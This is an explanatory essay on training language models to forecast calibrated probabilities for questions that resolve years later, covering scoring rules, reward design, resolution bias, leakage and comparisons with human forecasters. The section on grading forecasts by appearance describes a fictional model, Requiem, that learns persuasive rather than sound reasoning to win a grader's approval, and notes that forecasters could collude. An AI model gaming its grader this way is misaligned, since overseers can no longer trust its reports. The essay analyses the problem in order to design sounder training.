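# Training language models to give calibrated forecasts on questions that resolve years later

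## What is calibration, and why do distant questions break the training signal?

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a treaty collapses within ten years. Large language models can produce such forecasts for almost any question, and developers can train them to produce better ones by comparing each forecast with what happened. A question *resolves* when its answer becomes known, and its *horizon* is the time between the forecast and that moment. The comparison is easy to make when the horizon is a month, but it comes too late to help when the horizon is fifteen years, and some questions never resolve. Researchers have therefore proposed substitutes for the missing outcome, including the model's own later forecasts, other people's forecasts, market prices and tests of logical consistency. Judging these substitutes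 requires knowing what the outcome does in ordinary training and how training goes wrong without it.

### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability occur. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 100 forecasts comes true, but the forecasts don't distinguish between the cardinals. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true and none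 of the others do, but the forecasts are more useful because they show which cardinals are more likely to be chosen.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a forecast of the temperature in Seattle on the Fourth of July is calibrated by construction if it simply repeats the historical record for that date. But such a forecast often lacks sharpness, meaning that it spreads its probability too widely to be of much use.

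The Brier score measures both qualities at once. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No, averaged over questions; lower is better. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the standard way of splitting it. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, call that probability q, and let f be the share of events in the group that happened. Then

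Brier score = average of (q − f)² + average of f(1 − f).

The first term is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, is small when the groups separate events that happen from events that do not. In the conclave example, the uniform forecaster has no calibration error and a refinement term of 0.0099. The second forecaster has a calibration error of 0.0005 and a refinement term of 0.0080, so its total of 0.0085 is better than the uniform forecaster's 0.0099. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that every score in the family described below can be split in the same way.

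Many important long-range questions concern rare events, where the Brier score leaves little room to improve on the base rate. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a 50% event but only 0.0475 for a 5% event. Paleka and colleagues observe that perfect foresight about the rare events in a mixed set can therefore improve the average score less than modest skill on the 50% events.

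### Scores that make honesty the best policy

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance and reports q. (For a language model, "believes" is shorthand for the probability that its information best supports.) The expected Brier score is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.21, while exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.25. The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event, so no report can remove it. The additional 0.04 comes from misreporting the probability.

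The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened; higher is better. Its expected value here is 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q), which also peaks at q = 0.7. With natural logarithms, the honest report of 0.7 averages −0.61 and a report of 0.9 averages −0.76. The log and Brier scores differ most at the extremes. The worst possible Brier score on a question is 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity.

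Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster can do no better on average than to report its belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, discusses the most natural one, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. If the forecaster believes an event has a 0.7 probability and reports q, its expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest when q is 1, so the forecaster should claim certainty.

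### From score to reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an output, a program computes a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes outputs with high rewards more likely. To train a forecaster, developers supply a question and news from before some past date, and the model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. The program looks up the answer and computes the reward with a proper score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five such scores as rewards. The model answered each question eight times, the program subtracted the average of the eight rewards from each one, and training favoured the attempts with above-average rewards. If the model made only two attempts, at 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happened, their Brier rewards would be −0.16 and −0.04, so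 training would move the model slightly towards the reasoning that led to 0.8. If the event did not happen, training would move it towards the reasoning that led to 0.6. Over thousands of questions, these adjustments cancel out when the forecasts match how often the events happen.

Developers usually train models to reason with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a known answer, and overconfidence isn't penalized. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to output its confidence with each answer, and subtracted the Brier score of that confidence from the usual reward. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers was 0.37 under the usual reward and 0.03 under the new one. Accuracy barely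 changed (63.0% and 62.1%).

Turtel and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days, and all the outcomes were known by the time of training. Without a known outcome, the program cannot compute a training signal.

### How the answer goes missing

Delay is the most obvious problem. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published forecasts of the chance of large earthquakes in California over the following 30 years. Lehmann (2025) notes in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* that nobody can score them properly before 2038. Developers retire language models long before 30 years have passed, so the outcomes could help train whatever model exists in 2038, but not the one whose forecast somebody needed decades earlier.

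Other questions never resolve. A government asks its advisers what two policies would do, adopts one, and never sees the effect of the other. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 methods for paying people for reports that nobody can check, and counts such causal effects among the standard cases. Counterfactual questions, such as what unemployment would have been without a tax cut that passed, also never resolve.

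A shortage of answers does not by itself distort the incentive to forecast honestly. If a developer scores a random tenth of the questions, every expected reward falls to a tenth, but the same forecast still earns the highest one. Lehmann makes this point about scientific studies: experts have reason to be honest about all ten studies if there is some chance that someone will try to replicate at least one. The incentive becomes distorted when a question's chance of being scored depends on its answer.

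Let p be the forecaster's belief in Yes and q its report. Suppose that a Yes receives a score with probability a, and a No with probability b. The expected Brier penalty is then

ap(1 − q)² + b(1 − p)q².

It is smallest where its derivative is zero, at ap(1 − q) = b(1 − p)q, which gives

q = ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

The log score gives the same result. If a and b are equal, they cancel, and the best report is p. If p = 0.2, a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the best report is 0.1/0.18, or about 0.56. To get the best report, the forecaster multiplies its true odds by a/b, which in this example changes them from one to four to five to four.

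This q is also the probability of Yes given that the question receives a score, so the distortion arises even without strategic behavior by the model. Among scored training questions whose correct forecast is 20%, 56% resolve Yes because most of the Nos are missing. Ordinary training then moves the model's forecasts on these questions to 56%. The model ends up well calibrated on the questions that developers could score, but badly wrong on the full set they asked.

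*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the general form for numerical quantities. If the weight on a proper score varies with the outcome, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution multiplied by that weight and rescaled. In the paper's simulation, looking only at high outcomes reversed the ranking of two forecasters. The first knew the mean of the distribution from which each observation came. The second added 2.5 to that mean every time, a large error when the observations had a standard deviation of 1. Over all 10,000 cases, the first had an average error of 0.64 and the second 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the sort that make the news, the first had an average error of 1.35 and the second 1.16.

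### Early Yes, late No

Many long-range questions have the lopsided form that the formula describes. "Will this happen before 2040?" can resolve Yes on any day before the deadline, but No only at the deadline. If training ends in 2030, some of these questions will have resolved Yes but none will have resolved No. Then b = 0, and the best report is 100% for any event that has some chance of happening before training ends.

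Even a few questions that resolve before their deadlines can bias a dataset. Lehmann examined 2,018 resolved questions from Metaculus, of which only 35 had deadlines after the day he collected the data. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of Yes, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. Paleka and colleagues found larger shares of early-resolved questions in two datasets for testing language models, at least 3.8% in one and at least 10% in the other. They give the example of a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The visitor can only know the answer already if it is Yes. Keeping only questions whose deadlines have passed removes the bias entirely, but it also excludes every question with a future deadline, including those developers would like to train on.

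Waiting for all the answers does not fully solve the problem for human forecasters, who care less about points they will receive later. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider a forecaster who values an early score 1 + r times as much as a late one. If e is the chance of an early Yes, the best report under the Brier score is (p + er)/(1 + er), which is the formula above with extra weight on Yes. They looked for this effect on Metaculus by comparing 775 questions that had a fixed resolution date with 798 that could resolve early, but only as Yes. Events forecast at 25% happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on the others. The gap remained when they balanced the topics and compared each of 202 forecasters' results on the two types of question. Impatience is a plausible cause, but a general habit of expecting too much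 change would produce much the same gap, and balancing topics does not rule that out.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell who admitted, of a question that would probably take five years to resolve No, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". They also found a platform rule that creates the same bias even in forecasters who aren't impatient. Good Judgment Open, among others, averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks, and the question otherwise stays open for a year. The forecast from those two weeks determines the whole score if the event happens (a = 1), but counts for only 2 weeks in 52 if it doesn't (b = 2/52). A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score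 by reporting 74%.

This can apply to a language model even if it does not discount later rewards, because the developers' cutoff date for collecting answers has the same effect.

Catastrophes produce the opposite error. Lehmann describes an employee whose firm asks for the probability that it will go bankrupt next quarter, with payment after the quarter ends. If the firm fails, there is no payment, so a = 0, and the employee's best report is 0 whatever they believe. The same is true of any event that would end the scoring, including a disaster that leaves nobody to run the training. Waiting longer doesn't help, because such an event can never appear in the training data as a Yes.

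### Grading a forecast by how it looks today

A developer who cannot wait for the outcome may have the forecast graded now, either by a person or by a second model trained to predict how people would judge it. Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, illustrates what could go wrong with a fictional model named Requiem, which in 2032 makes superb forecasts a week or two ahead. In August, a user asks it about an election in November, and its reasoning is more polished than in its short-range work, which tends to be dry and hedged. Events then diverge from that reasoning, even on intermediate points that Requiem's short-range record suggests it should have got right. This happens because training checked Requiem's forecasts against actual outcomes only if they resolved within about a month, and relied on a grader's opinion for the rest.

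The story is invented, but simple algebra shows how the mechanism works. Suppose the grader privately estimates the probability as j and scores the forecast by its squared distance from j. The model then scores best by reporting j, whatever its own information supports. Because the grader reads the model's reasoning before settling on j, the model can also raise its reward by learning which arguments persuade graders, and a confident, well-organised argument persuades them whether or not it is right. A competent grader catches bad arithmetic and neglected base rates, so the early stages of training may improve the forecasts. Once the grader can no longer distinguish sound reasoning from reasoning that only seems sound, the model earns further reward by seeming sound. Arun thinks Requiem was largely able to forecast the election well, but its training never gave it an incentive to do so.

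Any replacement for the outcome must therefore do what scoring against the outcome did, which is to give the forecaster the best expected score for reporting what it actually believes. This must hold even for events that might happen early or end the scoring.

The training signal also has to reward research, which a proper scoring rule does automatically. A forecaster at 50% expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. If research is equally likely to move the forecast to 20% or 80%, the expected penalty falls to 0.16, and the 0.09 reduction is the reward for the effort. A fixed reward gives no such incentive, and neither does scoring against a proxy that the forecaster can predict just as well without the research.

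The last requirement is that the forecaster gain nothing by manipulation. Some forecasts influence the events they describe, but for most questions the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. Substitutes for the outcome are easier to manipulate. Persuasive prose can sway a grader, and two forecasters whose rewards depend on each other's reports can agree on an answer in advance.

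## How are models trained on questions that have already resolved?

A language model's knowledge ends with its training data, so developers can ask it to forecast events that happened afterward and score its answers immediately. This gives them thousands of questions with known outcomes, but only at horizons shorter than the time between the end of the training data and the present.

### From a dated article to a reward

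In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used only news articles published by a cutoff date to generate yes-or-no questions about later events. A second language model then used later news to resolve each question. This model's mistakes add noise to the rewards, but the forecaster can't learn to influence its resolutions because it isn't given the forecaster's reasoning.

Turtel and colleagues give an example in their later comparison of scoring rules. The forecast date is December 3, 2025, and the question is whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire before March 1, 2026. The model receives the conditions for a Yes (a written agreement signed by both governments, not an informal understanding) and summaries of ten news articles, the latest from December 2.

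The model chooses its words partly at random, so several attempts at the same question reach different forecasts. Suppose four attempts at the ceasefire question end at 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The program subtracts the average of the four Brier rewards from each attempt's reward, and the difference is that attempt's *advantage*.

| Forecast | Reward if No | Advantage if No | Reward if Yes | Advantage if Yes |
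|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.01 | +0.115 | −0.81 | −0.285 |
| 20% | −0.04 | +0.085 | −0.64 | −0.115 |
| 30% | −0.09 | +0.035 | −0.49 | +0.035 |
| 60% | −0.36 | −0.235 | −0.16 | +0.365 |

Training strengthens or weakens the reasoning behind each attempt in proportion to its advantage. The 10% attempt has the highest advantage if there is no ceasefire, and the 60% attempt has the highest if there is one, so the 30% attempt never ranks first on a single question. But if events like this happen 30% of the time, the 30% attempt has the highest average advantage over many questions, at +0.035, compared with +0.025 for the 20% attempt, −0.005 for 10% and −0.055 for 60%.

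Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this randomness impairs training. Levy trained a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on the correct answer. In another, the program drew Yes or No, using the correct answer as the percentage chance of Yes, and the reward depended on the draw. Levy ran the random version twice. One run's results were closer to those from training on correct answers, and the other's were closer to those of a model that had learned only the answer format. Levy therefore preferred to train on market prices. The studies below trained on outcomes, and most used thousands of questions so that the luck would average out.

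### Adjustments that distort the reward

Developers took this procedure, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from training on mathematics and code. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In forecasting, this division changes which reported probability is best.

In the ceasefire example, the standard deviation is 0.139 if the answer is No and 0.239 if it is Yes. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks what the model learns from a Yes more than what it learns from a No. For a 30% event, the average advantages become +0.22, +0.28, +0.22 and −0.73, so the 20% attempt now has the highest. The same distortion arises when developers score more of the Nos than the Yeses. Putting a = 1/0.239 and b = 1/0.139 into the formula for missing answers gives a best report of 20%. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves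 the general version for questions with any number of possible answers.

The distortion gets worse as the attempts converge. Suppose they are all close to 30%, and 30% of such questions resolve Yes. A Yes pushes the forecasts up and a No pushes them down, and the division makes the two pushes equally strong. Because 70% of the pushes are downward, the forecasts drift towards zero. Without the division, each upward push is stronger by a ratio of seven to three, which exactly offsets its being less frequent.

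Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, identified this drift towards overconfidence for yes-or-no outcomes and found that models stayed calibrated without division by the standard deviation. Ye and colleagues confirmed the drift on forecasting questions with both Brier and log rewards. The division made both scores worse, but the answer the model rated most likely was right about as often, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

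Many developers also add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. Suppose the right forecast is 30%, but the original model gives the 60% answer four times as often as the 30% answer. The expected Brier reward is 0.09 higher for the 30% answer. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of the 30% answer by e^(0.09/0.1), or about 2.5. Even after perfect training, the model would still give the 60% answer more often than the 30% answer. For these reasons, Turtel and colleagues left out both the division and the penalty.

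### Gains at horizons of days and weeks

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 questions with horizons from days to several weeks, using the log reward and four attempts per question. The model's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, fell from 0.22 to 0.10. On 500 test questions generated the same way as the training questions, the Brier score improved by 19%, from 0.243 to 0.198, and the calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.06.

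The original model was easy to improve, since answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. But the trained model also beat an untrained model seven times its size, which scored 0.211 on the Metaculus questions. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the original model helped very little (0.239).

On a yes-or-no question, bad reasoning often leads to the right answer by luck. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a small model, OpenForecaster, mainly on questions where it had to name the answer, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. Language models wrote the 52,183 questions from about 248,000 news articles. OpenForecaster gives its best guess and a probability q that the guess is right. The Brier part of its reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

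If a guess has a chance c of being right, reporting c as the confidence earns an average reward of c². A 10% guess therefore earns 0.01, barely more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added 1 for each right answer, which raises the average reward for the 10% guess to 0.11 without changing the best probability to report. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose without worsening the Brier score.

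OpenForecaster received news only up to a month before each question's resolution date, so it forecast at least a month ahead. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger open model from OpenAI.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions that had not yet resolved, waiting a day for the answers. Each evening, three small models forecast about 500 events due the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F. The models searched the web, and the system stored their searches, reasoning and forecasts. The next evening, it looked up the outcomes, calculated rewards from the Brier scores and updated the models. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over eight days of training. The system could store forecasts on ten-year questions in the same way, but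 it would have to wait ten years to calculate the rewards.

Even at a horizon of one day, the system discarded about 36% of the questions because it could not find their answers on time. If websites report a Yes sooner than a No, discarding these questions brings back the bias from scoring the two unequally. Han and colleagues also let the models visit prediction-market websites, so some of the improvement may come from learning to look up the market's price.

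AlphaBet, from October 2026, also does its own searching, but in an archive of dated news. Ye and colleagues trained it from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast each event at several dates before it resolved, which gave 3,965 training tasks. On two sets of test questions from March to May 2026, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 and from 0.612 to 0.528. (These questions can have more than two possible answers, and the score adds up the squared errors over all of them. Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.771 and 0.680.)

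On the first set, a version trained on one date per event reached only 0.668. The benefit of training on several dates was 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of resolution and 0.072 for those made more than 14 days before. The single-date version had about a quarter as many distinct tasks, so part of that benefit may come from more varied training.

Ye and colleagues also checked whether AlphaBet had become better at searching or at forecasting. Given the same articles, AlphaBet scored about 0.06 better than the original model. Other models' scores improved by only 0.011 to 0.016 when they were given the articles AlphaBet had found instead of those the original model had found. Most of the gain therefore came from AlphaBet getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

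### One optimum, five habits

These studies used different models and questions as well as different rewards, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the reward. Turtel and colleagues changed only the reward in their August 2026 comparison. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 of 8,041 questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days and tested it on the other 965. Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score and two scores from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the forecast probability. The beta family lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors matter most.

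| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average length in tokens (word fragments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

For comparison, answering every test question with the base rate of 28.5% would score 0.204.

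All five rewards are strictly proper, but they differ in how strongly they correct a wrong forecast. If an event has probability p and the model reports q, the expected reward changes with q at the rate

w(q)(p − q).

This is zero at q = p for any weight w(q), so the optimum is always the same. For the Brier reward, the weight is 2 everywhere. For the log reward, it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at 50% and 21 at 5%. A model that reports 5% when it should report 2% therefore gets a correction about ten times as strong from the log reward as from the Brier reward. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities. Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight near 50%, where the weight is more than 100,000 times the weight at 5%.

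With unlimited questions and training, a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same forecasts under all five, but these runs lasted only 200 steps. Fewer than three in ten questions resolved Yes, so many of the right forecasts were low. Beta(8,8) hardly corrects errors in low forecasts, which may be why it improved calibration so little.

Some of the smaller differences were luck. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random starting points each, the average Brier scores were 0.165 and 0.166. The log reward still had the lower average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), though its worst run had a higher error than the best Brier run. More consistently, a statistical breakdown of the errors showed that forecasts from the Brier-trained models contained more information about the outcomes, while those from the log-trained models had less random noise.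 Averaging several forecasts removes much of the noise, so the Brier reward may suit developers who plan to average, and the log reward may suit those who will act on a single forecast. The evidence for this comes from one model and one set of questions.

### When the answer leaks into the past

Good scores on past questions mean little if the answers could have leaked to the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaks through the material a model reads from leaks through its earlier training. Paleka and colleagues give examples of both. In one, they searched the web for "jan 6", restricting results to before 2020, and got pages about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Even if every page is old, the search engine's selection of pages reflects later events.

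They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with an official knowledge cutoff of October 2023, when Biden met Xi that year. Its answer identified no meeting. When the prompt stated that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting.

A question can give away its own answer too. In a published dataset, Paleka and colleagues found a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless it had happened. Even weak classifiers were right on more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset.

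Leaks do more damage in training than in testing, because training rewards the model for finding them. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected for OpenForecaster contained the answer in their own text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, but training improved it after another model had rewritten the questions to remove the leaks. Further filtering for clear, well-formed questions gave better results with only 10,000 of them.

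One question can also reveal the answer to another. For example, a model trained on the result of an election can infer who won the primary. Paleka and colleagues warn that sorting the training questions by date does not fully solve this, and Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training on sorted and shuffled questions.

Archives that never change are the best protection against leaks through search. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of the world's news, and the one-month gap before resolution further reduced the risk of leaks from misdated articles. In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) replayed 216 resolved Polymarket questions against a frozen archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. For each question, the database returned only text written up to a cutoff, usually the day before the market closed. They then compared each forecast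 with both the outcome and the market price at the cutoff.

Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested. Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.234 to 0.179. But the test used questions selected for how strongly the archive supported the correct answer, so search probably helps less on questions in general. A frozen archive also doesn't prevent a model from using answers it learned in earlier training. The simplest safeguard against that is to use only events that happened after the model's release.

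### How models compare with the best human forecasters

Live tournaments avoid most of these problems, and in 2026 the best AI systems matched expert humans in several. ForecastBench is a public benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and several systems, including entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that constantly improving AI systems were being compared with a human baseline from two years earlier.

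Metaculus has its human experts and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a difference far too small to rule out chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate Metaculus tournament in late August.

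Matching experts is easier when the forecaster can see a market price. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price with each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated in August that 442 forecasters had scored worse than that price. After correcting for the number of forecasters on the benchmark (527), none had reliably beaten it, including the superforecasters, so a system that simply repeated the price would have been hard to beat on these questions.

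Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. The open problem, in Alexander's view, is how quickly this skill declines on other kinds of questions, such as what would happen if a given party won an election.

The tournaments also don't show how much training on outcomes contributed. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks questions into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. AlphaBet allows a more direct comparison, because Ye and colleagues compared a single trained model's forecasts with the crowd's on the same questions. On average (geometric mean), AlphaBet gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability the crowd gave it.

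## Does calibration learned over months hold over years?

The models described so far learned from questions that resolved within days or months. If that training gives a model a general habit of calibration, developers could ask it about 2040 without needing a substitute for outcomes that haven't happened yet. This hope is reasonable because some practices that make short-range forecasts calibrated also apply to long-range ones, such as starting from how often similar events happen and avoiding extreme probabilities when the evidence is thin. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda based on a survey of experts, suggested testing whether people who are calibrated over short and medium horizons are also calibrated over long ones.

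Forecasts almost always become less accurate as the horizon lengthens, but they can stay calibrated. A forecaster can be calibrated about events in 2045, for example, by stating the base rate. To do this, a model would have to recognize how little it knows, and also know the right base rate for a horizon at which nobody has scored its forecasts.

### Why the habit might not carry over

Base rates change with the horizon. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each month, its chance of happening within T months is 1 − 0.99^T, which is 3% for three months and 70% for ten years. A model trained on questions that resolve within 90 days mostly learns that things stay as they are. Fewer than 30% of the questions in Turtel and colleagues' comparison of rewards resolved Yes. A model that expected as little change over ten years would give probabilities that were far too low.

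The useful evidence also changes with the time horizon. News articles help with a ceasefire question that closes in March, but a question about 2045 may depend on birth rates or the falling cost of a technology. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, was a good guide for nearly 50 years, whereas one suggested limit for geopolitical forecasts is about five years. Trends also end, sometimes because the system that produced them changes, and few 90-day questions cover a period in which that happens.

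A model could also learn to treat distant questions differently, as the fictional Requiem did in Arun's story. Each question states its deadline, so the model can tell which ones are distant, and training on questions due within 90 days never penalizes poor calibration at longer horizons. Whether a model does this depends on how it generalizes.

### People's forecasts one to five years ahead

PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record predictions, has some of the longest public records. One set of 47,548 forecasts includes 1,369 made more than five years before the question resolved. These had a better average Brier score (0.140) than forecasts made less than a year ahead (0.162), probably because people asked easier questions about the distant future. On any single question, forecasts tend to improve as the resolution date approaches.

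Calibration got worse at long horizons because events happened less often than people expected. A straight line fitted to regular users' forecasts implies that events given a 60% chance happened about 55% of the time when the horizon was under a year and about 41% of the time when it was over five years. The long-range fit was poor, so these figures are rough. They may also exaggerate the problem, because horizons were measured from the forecast to the actual resolution. A ten-year question that resolved Yes after six months counted as a six-month question, which left too few Yeses in the long-range group.

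Even users who had made more than 100 predictions still expected too many events to happen when they forecast more than a year ahead. Overall, they were much less overconfident than users who had made only one prediction. Their Brier score would have been best if their forecasts had been moved 5.6% of the way towards 50%, compared with 47.8% for the one-prediction users. About three-quarters of all the forecasts had horizons under a year, so the experienced users had practised mainly on short questions.

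The combined forecast of Metaculus users showed a similar pattern on 798 questions. It was very well calibrated within a year of resolution, but further out it also gave too much probability to Yes, and its Brier score rose from 0.151 to about 0.17.

Data from the Good Judgment Project, the research tournament that identified the superforecasters, are more encouraging about accuracy. Open Philanthropy's 2019 review *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports how well the project's forecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. But this measure doesn't reflect calibration, because it would stay the same if every forecaster halved all their probabilities.

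The psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts measured both the calibration and the informativeness of their forecasts. Open Philanthropy reports that the typical gap between the experts' probabilities and the observed frequencies was about 15 percentage points at one to two years and 16 points at horizons of mostly three to five years. Their forecasts predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes at the shorter horizons and 13% at the longer ones. The longer-range forecasts were therefore less informative but not much less calibrated, although a gap of 15 points was already poor.

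### Forecasts that have waited ten years or more

Open Philanthropy also looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Precise forecasts could also be hard to check. Researchers judging a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000 had to choose between two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 or over.

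Few of the old forecasts came with probabilities, so their calibration can't be calculated. A follow-up study commissioned by Open Philanthropy mistakenly treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the study marked it wrong by 13 years because the antennas had been there since 1972.

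One small study avoided most of these problems. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored probabilities that people gave in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years ahead. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each group estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. The table gives the Brier scores.

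| Topic and horizon | Share of changes that happened | Always forecasting that share | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

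The third column is hard to beat because nobody in 1997 could have known how many changes would happen by 2022. The forecasters still beat it at 10 and 25 years on both topics, though their lead on borders shrank from 0.04 to 0.02. Their calibration was also good. At 25 years, the average forecast was 6 percentage points too high for nuclear weapons and 3 points too low for borders. Across all horizons, the calibration part of the Brier score was 0.002 or 0.003, equivalent to a typical gap of about 5 points.

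This is the best evidence that people can stay calibrated over decades, but the conditions were favourable. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, so that the forecasters had a reasonable chance of doing well. The scale went up in steps of 10 points, and 65% of answers were zero. Answers of zero look well calibrated when most of the events don't happen.

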